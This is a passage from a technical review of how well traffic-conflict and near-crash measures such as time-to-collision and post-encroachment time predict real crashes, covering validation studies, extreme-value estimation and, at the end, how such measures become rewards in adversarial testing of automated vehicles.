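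| Type of conflict | Conflicts per day | Conflicts per year | Crashes per million conflicts | Expected crashes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles travelling in the same direction | 1,000 | 209,000 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 20 | 4,200 | 671 | 2.8 |

The left-turn conflicts make up 2 percent of the total but account for about 90 percent of the 3.1 expected crashes. An engineer who pooled the two types would get a single ratio of about 15 per million. If left-turn conflicts then doubled to 40 a day, the pooled estimate would rise by only 2 percent, while the separate ratios would give 5.9 crashes a year.

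Svensson (1998), in *A method for analysing the traffic process in a safety perspective*, gives Hauer and Garder's definition: a valid technique is one whose estimates are unbiased and have an acceptably small variance. An estimate is biased if it is wrong on average, as it would be if an engineer took the ratio from a city where drivers crash more often per conflict. Its variance depends on errors in both the conflict count and the ratio. If these errors are independent and not too large, then approximately

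(relative error of the estimate)² = (relative error of the count)² + (relative error of the ratio)²

where the relative error is the standard deviation divided by the mean. With errors of 20 percent in the count and 50 percent in the ratio, the estimate has an error of 54 percent. Watching the junction for longer might halve the error in the count, but the total would only fall to 51 percent.

Whether a relative error of 54 percent is satisfactory depends on how long it would take to match it with a crash record. A crash record has about the same relative error when it covers a period with 3.4 expected crashes. Collecting one takes almost seven years at a junction with one crash every two years, so the conflict study is clearly worth having there, but it takes only ten months at a junction with four crashes a year. A similar comparison of variances in *Traffic Conflicts Technique Fundamental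 Issues* favours conflicts at sites with fewer than four crashes a year.

All this requires a ratio that engineers can estimate precisely and that is stable across places and times. The Kansas City ratios varied a great deal. For left-turn conflicts at busy intersections with traffic lights, the standard deviation was about 1,000 per million, larger than the mean of 671, although much of that spread probably came from chance variation in small crash counts. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) compared hard braking with crashes on road segments in Virginia and California. The association was positive in both states, but the coefficient was more than ten times larger in Virginia.

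### Why correlation is a poor yardstick

A technique can satisfy Hauer and Garder's definition and still correlate weakly with crash counts. Suppose the ratio of expected crashes to conflicts is the same at every junction and engineers know the number of conflicts perfectly. The junctions average two expected crashes each over the study period, with a standard deviation of 0.6 between them. Because recorded crashes vary by chance around the expected number, their correlation with conflicts is only about 0.39. If the junctions differ more, with a standard deviation of 2, the correlation rises to 0.82, even though the technique is perfect in both cases.

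Oppe (1977), in *Some Notes on "What Tasks Is a Traffic Conflicts Technique Intended For?"*, used a correction from psychological testing to deal with this chance variation. If crash counts from two periods correlate at 0.5, one period's count correlates with the underlying expected number of crashes at √0.5, or 0.71. Suppose that conflicts, measured without error, would correlate with that expected number at 0.8. If repeated conflict counts correlate with each other at 0.9, a single conflict count correlates with the expected number of crashes at 0.8 × √0.9, or 0.76, and is a better guide than the crash record. If they correlate at only 0.7, the result is 0.67 and the crash record is better.

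### Product, process and relative validity

A surrogate measure's ability to estimate crash numbers is often called product validity. Svensson distinguishes it from process validity, which is how well conflicts can be used to describe the events that lead to crashes. Engineers need process validity when they watch conflicts to decide what to repair. If most conflicts at a junction begin with drivers misjudging a gap but most crashes begin with drivers running a red light, a longer sight line may prevent many conflicts but few crashes.

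Process validity is difficult to test because crash reports contain so little information about the seconds before impact. Hydén's 1987 comparison of conflicts with injury crashes could only start from the moment someone began to brake or swerve. The two looked much alike from then on, but the comparison didn't show how the road users had got into danger. Li, Shahane and colleagues cite an earlier proposal that near-crashes should stand in for crashes only if the two have similar causes and their frequencies are strongly correlated. Researchers have mainly tested the correlation, since comparing causes requires detailed crash investigations.

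A measure has relative validity, a weaker standard than product validity, if it correctly shows which of two sites or designs is safer, even if it cannot show by how much. The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Measures From Traffic Simulation Models* adopted this standard for simulated conflicts, which need not match real crash numbers as long as they rank intersection designs correctly.

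Johnsson argues that relative validity is also much easier to test. A researcher needs only two kinds of site whose safety ranking is already known, and can use a looser threshold, which yields more events in less time. But the test is only as reliable as the earlier studies that established the ranking. It also gives no reason to think that a design with twice as many conflicts per encounter is twice as dangerous.

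Counting all conflicts alike can even make the safer design look worse if the mix of conflicts changes. Suppose a new signal at the intersection in the table halves the left-turn conflicts to 10 a day, while longer queues raise the same-direction conflicts to 1,200. The total rises from 1,020 to 1,210, but at the same ratios of crashes to conflicts, the expected crashes fall from 3.1 to 1.8 a year.

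### Is a conflict an early stage of a crash?

Researchers can test product and relative validity without explaining why conflicts and crashes are related. The explanation matters when an engineer wants to apply a ratio between the two somewhere new. Researchers have explained the relationship in two different ways, which Güttinger described in 1982.

Under one definition, a conflict is a dangerous situation that comes before any evasive action. If the action fails, the road users crash, so every such crash was first a conflict, and the crash-to-conflict ratio is the rate at which evasive action fails. Under the other definition, a conflict is an event in which evasive action has already succeeded. It can no longer become a crash, so the ratio only compares the counts of two separate outcomes.

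Supporters of the parallel picture point out that the road users in a recorded conflict did not collide, and would not collide if exactly the same thing happened again. Svensson accepts this for any single conflict, but replies that engineers use groups of similar conflicts with slightly different circumstances, some of which would have ended in a crash with somewhat worse luck. According to Johnsson, a factor that is always present in crashes and absent from conflicts, or the reverse, would undermine this reply. For instance, if most crashes at a site involve drivers who never looked up, conflicts between attentive drivers provide little information about those crashes.

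### The causal model

*Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, by Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, combines both views in one model with three variables. The initial conditions *u* include the speeds, the distances and the driver's reaction time. The evasive action *x* might be how hard the driver brakes. The outcome *y*, such as the distance left between the vehicles, depends on *u* and *x*, and a crash occurs when *y* falls below a critical value. The evasive action can also depend on the initial conditions, since drivers usually brake harder when they are in more danger.

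For each set of initial conditions there is a weakest evasive action that would prevent the crash. Davis and colleagues use it as the scale of severity, which is close to the idea behind required deceleration. They then sort all encounters by this minimum and write the probability of a crash as

P(crash) = sum over severity levels of P(encounter has this severity) × P(evasive action is too weak at this severity)

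Crashes can therefore come from encounters of almost any severity. Suppose that among a million encounters, 10,000 need gentle braking and 100 need hard braking, and that drivers fail to brake enough in 1 of every 10,000 gentle cases and 1 of every 50 hard ones. The gentle cases then produce one expected crash and the hard ones two. If drivers failed half as often, dangerous situations would be just as common, but the expected crashes would halve. The ratio of crashes to conflicts thus depends on how people respond as well as on the road.

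Davis and colleagues also use the model to define a near miss strictly. In a "close encounter", as they call it, no crash occurred, but the next weaker evasive action would have led to one. Recorded movements alone are not enough to identify such an event, because someone has to calculate what would have happened if the driver had taken that weaker action.

They illustrate this with five pairs of cars that braked on an American motorway without colliding. For each pair they estimated the weakest braking that would have prevented a collision, then used earlier tests of surprised drivers to calculate the probability that a driver would brake less hard than that. In three pairs the probability was practically zero. In the other two, which needed 4.4 and 5.2 metres per second squared, it was 0.004 and 0.138. The probabilities add up to 0.142 expected crashes, almost all from one pair, whereas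 a simple count would have given all five pairs the same weight.

The calculation assumes that the drivers on the motorway would brake like the surprised drivers in the tests. The model also assumes that stronger evasive action never causes a crash that weaker action would have avoided. This is reasonable when a driver brakes behind another car, but not when a driver swerves into the next lane. *New Traffic Conflict Measure Based on a Potential Outcome Model* (2019) includes such cases, and argues that nobody can fully observe the initial conditions in real traffic. Cameras record speeds and distances, but not whether a driver was tired or looking at a phone.

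### Extrapolating from the most severe encounters

The extreme-value method treats crashes as the far end of a continuous scale of severity and estimates how often traffic reaches that end. It does not require choosing a crash-to-conflict ratio. Hydrologists use the same mathematics to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

The analyst first records one value per encounter, usually minimum TTC or PET, and then selects the most severe values. The block-maxima method divides the recording into equal periods and keeps the worst value from each. The peaks-over-threshold method keeps every value beyond a chosen threshold. *Using extreme value theory to evaluate the leading pedestrian interval* (2023) prefers thresholds because block maxima waste data. If the two worst encounters of the week fall in the same period, the analyst discards one of them.

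The next step is to fit a curve to the selected values. For peaks over a threshold this is the generalised Pareto distribution. If *d* is how far TTC falls below the threshold, then

P(TTC falls at least *d* below the threshold) = (1 + ξ*d* / σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ determines how quickly the tail decays. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*d*/σ). Analysts often reverse the sign of TTC first so that larger values are more dangerous, as in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026), but the result is the same.

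A crash corresponds to a TTC of zero, so the analyst sets *d* equal to the threshold to get the probability that an encounter below the threshold ends in a crash. The analyst then multiplies this probability by the number of such encounters in the recording and scales the result to a full year to get the expected number of crashes per year.

Suppose a camera records 200 encounters with a minimum TTC below 1.5 seconds in 80 hours, and there are 4,000 hours of similar traffic in a year. That makes 10,000 such encounters a year. If σ is 0.15 seconds and ξ is zero, the probability that a given encounter reaches a TTC of zero is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, and the estimate is 0.45 crashes a year.

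That figure was estimated without crash records, which makes the method attractive, but it is very sensitive to the shape of the tail. With ξ at 0.05, the estimate rises to 3.0 crashes a year. With ξ at −0.05, it drops to 0.01, and at −0.1 the curve ends exactly at zero TTC, so crashes appear impossible. With 200 values, the standard error of ξ is about 0.07, so the data could not reliably distinguish between these estimates.

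The threshold also matters, because one that is too lenient lets ordinary encounters influence the shape of the tail, and one that is too strict leaves few values. Liu (2025), in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation*, warns that an arbitrary choice can bias the estimate and proposes estimating the threshold together with the rest of the model.

*Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) states the assumption behind the calculation, which is that the process is smooth enough to extrapolate to unobserved levels. In the standard version, the selected values must also be roughly independent and come from stable conditions. Some analysts relax the requirement of stable conditions by letting the distribution vary with traffic. Songchitruksa and Tarko did so with PET at intersections in 2006, and their estimates were consistent with crash records at some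 of the intersections.

A more troubling possibility is that crashes and near misses come from different populations. Davis and colleagues trace this concern to a 1996 study of car-following, in which the fitted curves gave crashes a probability of zero. Attentive drivers may produce a distribution whose tail ends short of a collision, while most crashes involve the occasional driver who does not react. More recordings of attentive drivers would then make the curve more precise without improving the crash estimate.

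### The exposure problem

Busy junctions have more conflicts and more crashes than quiet ones. A measure may therefore correlate with crashes only because both rise with exposure, the number of opportunities for a crash. Suppose that at every junction, however dangerous, one encounter in twenty has a minimum TTC below 4 seconds and so counts as a conflict. If crashes also rise with traffic, conflicts will correlate with them, but an engineer would learn just as much by counting vehicles.

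Lenient thresholds make this more likely because they include more ordinary encounters. In Johnsson's recordings of cyclists and motor vehicles at nine Scandinavian junctions, an average of 88 to 98 percent of encounters, depending on the country, had a PET below 5 seconds, so counting these events is almost the same as counting encounters.

Oppe's data from 24 Dutch intersections show how hard it can be to find a better predictor of crashes than traffic volume. Crash counts from one period correlated with those from the next at 0.65. The product of the traffic volumes on the two crossing roads, which involves no judgement of danger, reached 0.59, and past injury crashes only 0.50. Oppe suspected that traffic volume predicted crashes so well because the intersections were much alike. Where layouts differ, a surrogate measure is more likely to capture something that a traffic count misses.

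A measure that predicts crashes only because both rise with traffic can still be valid in Hauer and Garder's sense, because a busy junction does have more expected crashes. But it would cost more than a traffic count and serve the same purpose. Researchers can test whether a measure adds anything by checking whether it improves a prediction based on traffic alone, or by comparing conflicts per encounter with crashes per encounter. Li, Shahane and colleagues take the second approach, using distance driven instead of encounters.

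Dividing by exposure can mislead because crashes may not rise in proportion to traffic. For instance, each cyclist is often safer where there are many cyclists. If researchers divide both conflicts and crashes by the same inaccurate traffic count, the shared error can also create a correlation between the two rates.

### What a successful validation allows

Each kind of evidence supports a different inference, and only where the roads and road users are similar to those in the study and the types of conflict, the measure, its method of calculation and its threshold are the same.

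| What a study finds | What an engineer may infer at similar sites |
|---|---|
| Conflicts multiplied by their ratios give unbiased estimates with a small variance | The expected number of crashes of those types |
| The measure puts designs in an order already known to be correct | Which of two comparable designs is safer, but not by how much |
| Conflicts and crashes unfold alike | Which causes of conflicts are likely to cause crashes too |
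| Extreme-value estimates agree with crash records | The expected number of crashes where no records exist |
| The measure improves on a prediction from traffic alone | Differences in danger that traffic volume does not explain |

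## What comparisons with real crashes have found

Conflict studies are common, but few researchers have checked their measures against crashes. Johnsson reviewed 239 publications, published by the end of 2015, that applied surrogate measures to traffic observed from the roadside. Only five studies had tested a measure based on time-to-collision against crashes, and seven had tested post-encroachment time.

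### The early tests

All five TTC studies reported a strong correlation between conflicts and crashes, but two of them used the same older observations, so the five results are not independent. The studies also judged success in different ways. Hydén, in 1977, looked at how much the ratio of crashes to conflicts varied, and gave separate results for motor vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. Lord, in 1996, was the only one to concentrate on pedestrians, and compared conflicts with the number of crashes that a model predicted from traffic flow. Conflicts also rise with traffic flow, so some correlation was to be expected whether or not the conflicts indicated danger. Even so, Lord found no correlation for PET and dropped it.

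Most of the other PET studies did find one. Three of the seven used the extreme-value method, but these were mainly about the method itself and called for more research before anyone relied on the results.

Early researchers had too few crashes to study, especially once they separated them by type. Johnsson notes that Migletz and colleagues already had this problem in their 1985 study, which produced the Kansas City ratios.

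### Simulated conflicts at 83 intersections

In 2008, the Federal Highway Administration tested its conflict software on 83 four-way intersections with traffic lights in British Columbia. According to insurance claims, the intersections averaged 38 crashes a year between vehicles. At least three years of claims were available for each intersection, which gives about 115 crashes at an average one. A total that size would vary by chance by only about 9 percent, which is too little to explain a weak result.

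The conflicts, however, were simulated. The researchers built each intersection in the traffic simulator VISSIM, simulated the morning peak hour five times, and counted conflicts using thresholds of 1.5 seconds for TTC and 5 seconds for PET. They then ranked the intersections by conflicts and by crashes, and did the same with average daily traffic in place of conflicts. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings agree exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. R² is the share of the variation in crashes that a model accounts for.

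| Comparison with recorded crashes | Simulated conflicts | Daily traffic volume |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, all crashes | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Rank correlation, rear-end crashes | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Rank correlation, lane-change crashes | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| R² of a model predicting crashes | 0.41 | 0.68 |

A traffic count therefore did better in every comparison. The Federal Highway Administration points out in its project summary, *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)*, that 0.41 is within the range earlier researchers had reported for traffic volume at similar intersections. But traffic volume reached 0.68 at these 83 intersections, which is the fairer comparison. Simulating only the morning peak may have weakened the results for conflicts. Daily traffic was 20 times the morning hour's at some intersections and 51 times at others, so the simulated hour represented the full day much better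 at some intersections than at others.

The researchers also tested whether conflicts could reveal danger that traffic volume does not explain. They used traffic volume to predict the normal number of crashes and conflicts at each intersection, then looked for intersections well above normal. Twenty had too many crashes and 12 had too many conflicts, but only one had too many of both. About three would be expected by chance. When the researchers ranked the intersections by how far they exceeded the normal values, the rank correlation between crashes and conflicts was practically zero (0.001 by one method and 0.033 by another). They caution that the rankings may have been distorted because crashes rose more than proportionally with traffic volume, while conflicts rose less than proportionally.

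For the same reason, the ratio of crashes to conflicts was not constant. In the fitted model, crashes rise with conflicts to the power of 1.4, so an intersection with twice as many conflicts has about 2.7 times as many crashes. Multiplying conflicts by a fixed ratio would therefore underestimate crashes at the busiest intersections.

The simulator also produced the wrong mix of conflicts. Crashes between vehicles on crossing paths, such as a left turn into oncoming traffic, made up 20 percent of the claims but only 0.2 percent of the simulated conflicts. The researchers had set simulated drivers to wait for larger gaps, because many vehicles drove through one another under the default setting. This change may have removed the conflicts that mattered most.

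Other simulators gave very different counts. For the morning peak at one intersection, VISSIM produced 85 conflicts, AIMSUN 271, Paramics 427 and TEXAS 2,178. Vasconcelos, Neto and colleagues explain in *Validation of the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model for Assessment of Intersection Safety* that such programs were built to study traffic flow and lack some of the driver behaviour a safety analysis needs. The poor results in British Columbia may therefore be due more to the simulated drivers than to TTC or PET.

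### Cyclists at Scandinavian intersections

Johnsson's 2020 thesis used video of real traffic, recorded for three weeks at each of 26 intersections with traffic lights in seven European countries. It concentrated on pedestrians and cyclists who cross the path of a turning vehicle. The plan was to compare conflicts with crashes at all 26 intersections, but two problems made that impossible.

The crash records were one problem. Johnsson fitted a model to crashes between cyclists and vehicles turning right, allowing for traffic volume. The model estimated that Danish and Belgian intersections had less than a tenth of the crash rate of Swedish ones, although Sweden has some of the safest roads in the world. This is probably because there were few crashes and police forces record very different shares of them.

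The other problem was finding the conflicts. For one day at each intersection, the project's staff traced the movements in every relevant encounter. For the rest of the three weeks, they traced only encounters that looked risky to an observer. The two methods never agreed on the most severe events, although they should have. At 15 intersections with both kinds of data, the full tracing found an average of 81 encounters a day with a PET below 1.5 seconds, while the observers had picked out about two. For minimum TTC below 1.5 seconds, the figures were 3.7 and 0.7. Specialists then watched the encounters with low values from the full day. Some were dangerous, but in many more the road users were in complete control.

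The remaining nine intersections, in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, had fully traced encounters between cyclists and turning vehicles but too few recorded crashes to compare directly. Johnsson estimated the expected number of crashes at each intersection from a model based on traffic volume, then adjusted the estimate using the intersection's own crash record.

| What was counted | R² with estimated crashes | Daily count, lowest to highest intersection |
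|---|---|---|
| All encounters | 0.73 | 51 to 369 |
| Minimum TTC below 4 s | 0.64 | 5 to 144 |
| Minimum TTC below 3 s | 0.58 | 3.5 to 85 |
| Minimum TTC below 2 s | 0.49 | 1.5 to 12 |
| Minimum TTC below 1.5 s | 0.05 | 0.8 to 3 |
| PET below 5 s | 0.76 | 49 to 330 |
| PET below 3 s | 0.73 | 47 to 307 |
| PET below 2 s | 0.59 | 39 to 228 |
| PET below 1 s | 0.00 | 13 to 64 |

In this study, the relationship between conflicts and crashes weakened as the thresholds became stricter, and then vanished. If conflicts are an early stage of crashes, the most severe ones should instead be the best guide to them. Conflicts with a post-encroachment time (PET) below 5 seconds were a slightly better guide than encounters alone, but they included nearly all encounters.

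Small counts explain part of this. No intersection had more than three encounters a day with a minimum TTC below 1.5 seconds, so a count from such a short period is mostly chance. Small counts are a weaker explanation for PET. Even the quietest intersection had 13 encounters a day with a PET below 1 second, and the busiest had 64, yet these counts had no relationship with estimated crashes.

The crash estimates used for comparison also favoured lenient thresholds. They start from traffic volume, so any measure that rises with traffic will tend to match them. Detecting dangers unrelated to volume could improve a measure's match only through the adjustment for recorded crashes, which were few.

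With nine intersections, a single value can also change the order of the results. The estimated crashes that the thesis lists for each intersection don't reproduce its published R² figures. They give about 0.35 for encounters and 0.60 for minimum TTC below 4 seconds, while the thesis reports 0.73 and 0.64. The most suspicious entry is for a Swedish intersection that had the most encounters, 369 a day, but only 0.11 estimated crashes a year. If that entry is correct, TTC did much better than encounters, but if it is a misprint, encounters may well have done better, as Johnsson concludes. The listed values also give an R² below 0.03 for minimum TTC below 1.5 seconds and for PET below 1 second, so the result for the strictest thresholds doesn't depend on that entry.

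Johnsson could calculate TTC in only 35 percent of the situations, because in the others the road users were never on a collision course. Some of these road users appeared to be on a collision course, but calculations from their exact outlines and paths showed that they would miss each other by a tiny gap in time. Roadside observers in the early studies would have estimated a TTC for these cases and counted them. The strong correlations from those studies therefore apply to a mixture of TTC and human judgement, and may not hold for TTC calculated by software.

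### Comparing countries and crossing designs

Counting conflicts per encounter removes much of the effect of traffic volume. In Johnsson's crash model, the Danish intersections were safer than the Norwegian and Swedish ones, which were about equal. Minimum TTC showed the same pattern, falling below 3 seconds in 9 percent of Danish encounters, 16 percent of Norwegian ones and 17 percent of Swedish ones. PET gave the opposite order, falling below 1 second in 31 percent of encounters in Denmark, 21 percent in Norway and 7 percent in Sweden. But the crash model's ranking of the countries came from police records, and differences in reporting had already made Sweden look implausibly dangerous.

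A second comparison used the expected safety of intersections instead of their crash records. Johnsson compared three Danish intersections, where cyclists ride in a painted lane beside the cars, with three Dutch ones, where a separate cycle track crosses the side road. Published reviews suggest that the separate crossings are less safe. Vehicles also turned faster at the Dutch intersections, and there is stronger evidence that speed makes crashes more likely and more serious than there is about the layouts. Johnsson therefore expected a good measure to show more danger at the Dutch intersections.

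Minimum time-to-collision (TTC) fell below 3 seconds in 29 percent of encounters at an average Dutch intersection and 8 percent at an average Danish one, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.01). The Dutch share was also higher at a threshold of 1.5 seconds, but that comparison rested on 20 Dutch and 8 Danish encounters, and the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.13).

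PET again gave the opposite result, falling below 1 second in 29 percent of Danish encounters and 18 percent of Dutch ones (p = 0.03). One possible reason is that PET does not account for speed, so it can be low when a driver turns slowly and passes close behind a cyclist without much danger.

This is the best evidence in the thesis that TTC measures more than traffic volume, although it comes from only three intersections of each design. The evidence supports lenient thresholds of 3 or 4 seconds.

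### Near-crashes recorded from inside cars

Cameras at an intersection rarely record a crash, but the cameras and radar in the 100-Car study's cars recorded 69 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 less serious incidents (Guo, 2010, *Estimating Crash Risk Using Naturalistic Driving Study Data*). Researchers could therefore watch what drivers did in the seconds before crashes and near-crashes.

Crashes and near-crashes differed most clearly in whether the driver reacted. In *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) found that drivers braked, steered or accelerated in 5 of 14 crashes with a vehicle ahead and in all 377 near-crashes of the same kind. Across all types of event, drivers reacted in 66 percent of crashes and 95 percent of near-crashes.

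The definition of a near-crash partly explains this gap. An event counted as one only if somebody had to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre, so a driver who looked away and avoided a crash by luck would not appear in the data. But the definition doesn't explain why nine of the 14 drivers who crashed into the vehicle ahead did not react. Guo and colleagues treat the reaction as part of the outcome, and argue that the same circumstances can cause both kinds of event. This is reasonable for studying what puts drivers in danger, but estimating the number of crashes also requires knowing how often drivers fail to react, and near-crashes provide little information about that.

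Crashes and near-crashes were more alike in other respects. Guo and colleagues counted how many of six complicating factors, such as distraction, bad weather or heavy traffic, were present in each event. Crashes averaged 2.0 and near-crashes 2.1, although the averages were 2.9 and 2.3 for events involving a vehicle ahead. Each additional near-crash a driver had was associated with a 23 percent higher crash frequency, perhaps partly because people who drive more have more of both.

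The ratio of crashes to near-crashes did not differ clearly by sex, age group, lighting or weather, but it did vary with traffic density, road surface condition, and whether the road was straight or curved. Guo and colleagues report R² values of up to 0.99 when they compare crash and near-crash counts across such conditions. These values are weaker evidence than they seem, because each comparison has only a few categories and people drive far more in some than in others. If most driving is on dry roads, most crashes and near-crashes will be too.

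Guo and colleagues use an invented example to show how a varying ratio of crashes to near-crashes can hide a real danger. In the example, drivers are distracted in 10 of 15 crashes but in only 50 of 150 samples of ordinary driving, so the odds of distraction are four times as high in crashes. Only 15 of 45 near-crashes involve distraction, because distracted drivers who get into trouble crash more often than attentive ones do. When the crashes and near-crashes are combined, the odds of distraction are only 1.4 times as high as in ordinary driving, and the effect is no longer statistically significant.

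The real data showed a milder version of this pattern. Adding near-crashes always lowered the estimated danger of a risk factor, such as drowsiness, but made the estimate more precise. Guo and colleagues conclude that near-crashes are useful in small studies, where they can help identify serious risk factors even though including them understates the danger.

A much larger American project, the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), later recorded driving in the same way. In its data, too, the driver's evasive manoeuvre helped to distinguish crashes from near-crashes, but the vehicle's motion before the event began did not.

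Researchers at Virginia Tech rated the severity of 2,000 SHRP 2 near-crashes by hand, then compared near-crashes of each severity with crashes and with ordinary driving. Their report for the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), supports using near-crashes to study events of moderate and high severity, and leaves their value for the most extreme crashes to future research. These conclusions concern whether near-crashes and crashes have similar characteristics and causes, and don't establish that a count of near-crashes accurately estimates the number of crashes.

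### Extreme-value estimates

The extreme-value method predicts a number of crashes, which researchers can check against real ones. Songchitruksa and Tarko's 2006 study of PET is still one of the most direct tests. They used eight hours of observation to estimate how many daytime right-angle collisions would occur in four years. *Selection bias in naturalistic driving studies*, by Jonasson, Rootzén and Zholud, reproduces the study's comparison for 12 intersections with traffic lights around Lafayette, Indiana. At one intersection the estimate was 387, too high to fit on a chart that runs to 50. Such an error is not surprising, because the method is very sensitive to the shape of the tail and eight hours can supply few severe encounters.

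Jonasson and colleagues also describe a test on a 2.3-mile stretch of US-23, an American highway. Researchers recorded 117 trips by 43 drivers and measured how soon each car would have crossed the edge of the road. They used the lowest value from each trip to predict 12 road departures a year. The recorded average was 1.8 road-departure crashes a year. The two figures may be compatible, because a car can leave the road without crashing, but the comparison shows little more than that the estimate was of a plausible size.

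In the 100-Car data, the TTCs of near-crashes predicted far fewer crashes than occurred. Jonasson and Rootzén (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, asked whether near-crashes with a vehicle ahead could predict the crashes in the same study. Of 384 such near-crashes, 29 had radar signals good enough to calculate a minimum TTC. The curve fitted to these values gave each event a roughly 1 in 5,000 chance of reaching a TTC of zero. For all the near-crashes and crashes together, that came to between 0.07 and 0.09 expected crashes, whereas the drivers had 14.

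All but two of these crashes happened in stop-and-go traffic, while the near-crashes with usable radar signals happened at higher speeds. The method had therefore extrapolated from one kind of event to another, as its critics had feared. Poor radar signals may have made the mismatch worse by excluding near-crashes in slow traffic. Jonasson and Rootzén conclude that the rear-end crashes in their study had little relevance for improving safety. If so, near-crashes at higher speeds might still be a good guide to serious rear-end crashes, but the study had too few serious crashes to test this.

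They also looked at whether behaviour became more extreme as minimum TTC fell. If low TTC values were a step towards a crash, one might expect drivers with lower values to be going faster or to have looked away for longer. They found no such relationship for speed or for time spent looking away in a three-second period. They found a hint of one for how long drivers glanced away from the road if they were already doing so when the trouble began, but the video was usable in only 25 cases.

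A field test covering 250,000 kilometres gave a more favourable result. In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung judged the extreme-value estimate of rear-end collisions reasonable compared with an estimate from crash statistics. The method can therefore estimate a sensible overall rate from driving without collisions. Estimating an overall rate is a less demanding test than predicting the crashes of particular drivers or which of several junctions will have the most.

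Some recent extreme-value work, such as Liu's 2025 method for setting the threshold, focuses on improving the statistics. Better statistics can reduce errors like the one at Lafayette, but they cannot correct for a sample that leaves out the kind of event that usually ends in a crash.

### How strong the evidence is, and where it is missing

Most of the favourable results come from comparing totals, such as conflicts and crashes at each intersection or near-crashes and crashes for each driver. Differences in traffic or distance driven could explain many of these results. When researchers allowed for traffic, simulated conflicts in British Columbia did not improve crash predictions, and PET ranked the European intersections in the wrong order. Minimum TTC with a threshold of 3 or 4 seconds gave the expected order both times, but the samples were very small. No study described here shows that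 the lowest TTC or PET values predict crashes best.

Many other measures have had no comparable test. Johnsson found no study up to 2015 that compared crash numbers with Delta-V, its extended version, or measures based on braking (such as required deceleration), changes in pedestrians' steps, or motorcyclists' swerving. Two newer measures, Cheng and colleagues' evasive acceleration and Li and colleagues' learned score, were also tested without crash numbers.

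The evidence is just as uneven across types of road user. In two of the five early TTC studies, fewer than 5 percent of the conflicts involved a pedestrian or cyclist. The Federal Highway Administration left pedestrians, cyclists, heavy lorries and single-vehicle crashes out of its simulations and crash counts. Johnsson intended to include pedestrians in the Scandinavian comparison but had too few recorded crashes. Extreme-value studies have concentrated on collisions between vehicles and seldom cover cars that hit a kerb or barrier or run off the road.

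Most roadside tests took place at urban intersections, and most in-car evidence concerns one vehicle following another. Cut-ins and merges, which are common in automated-vehicle testing, have received much less attention. Researchers know least about the most severe crashes. Only two of the crashes in Johnsson's Swedish records were fatal, and the 100-Car study counted any contact with an object as a crash, however slight.

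## How a surrogate measure becomes a reward

Traffic engineers can use a surrogate measure directly, by counting how often it falls below a threshold, but testers have to turn it into a reward. There are several ways to do this, and they can lead the same search to very different behaviour even if they all use time-to-collision (TTC).

### Why collisions alone give little guidance

The simplest reward is 1 for a collision and 0 for anything else. It matches what the tester is looking for, but it gives the search no information before the first collision. Suppose one in 10,000 cut-ins ends in a collision and each takes 30 seconds to simulate. A program that picks cut-ins at random needs 10,000 runs on average to find one, or about 83 hours. A genetic algorithm does no better, because all its candidates score 0.

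Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse because the adversary may need to take a long series of suitable actions before it receives any reward. If a collision requires the right choice among five options at each of ten successive decisions, random exploration succeeds about once in 10 million attempts.

Some searches also reward the adversary for likely actions, so that the failures they find are plausible. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that if nothing else rewards progress towards a failure, the adversary may learn to take only likely actions and never find one. In their simulation, a car approaches a pedestrian who is crossing the road, and the usual remedy is to reward a short distance between the two. They avoided the need for this reward by using go-explore, an algorithm that returns to situations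 it has already reached and explores from there. Go-explore found failures in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve.

A collision-only reward can work where collisions are easy to cause. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains an adversary on a simulated highway with a reward of 1 if only the vehicle under test collides, 0.5 if both collide, −1 if only the adversary collides, and 0 otherwise. This reward was enough to produce many collisions.

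Elsewhere, the search needs a graded measure such as TTC to tell safe runs apart.

### Scoring a run by its worst moment

A search over scenario parameters needs one score for each run. One option is the minimum TTC with its sign reversed, so that a higher score means more danger, plus a bonus if the vehicles collide:

reward = collision bonus − minimum TTC

Under this reward, an adversary gains nothing by staying close to the vehicle under test. Once TTC has fallen to 1 second, keeping it there for another ten seconds does not change the score.

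The drawback is that the score ignores all but one moment of a run. In *Evaluating Two Semantics for Falsification using an Autonomous Driving Example*, Ramezani, Smallbone and colleagues (2019) show how this can leave a search without direction. They simulated a car with adaptive cruise control following another car, and varied how hard the leading car first accelerated and then braked. They scored each of 400 runs by the smallest margin between the actual gap and a minimum safe distance.

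When the leading car accelerated hard and barely braked, it pulled away for the entire run, so the smallest margin was always the one at the start. Every scenario in this region therefore had the same score. The failures occurred when the leading car accelerated hard and then braked hard, but an optimiser starting in the flat region could not have used differences in score to move towards them.

The average margin over the run did vary in this region. Ramezani and colleagues used the average only for safe runs and gave failed runs a negative score, so a safe run could not outrank a failure, however small its average margin. They did not test whether using the average finds failures sooner.

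### Adding up danger over time

A reward can also use the whole run by adding up danger at every time step. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021), an early system for generating scenarios on a large scale, altered the paths of vehicles in recorded traffic and simulated what the tested vehicle's laser sensors would have detected. Its reward added up a collision term over all time steps and included another for how far the tested vehicle's planned path departed from a human driver's.

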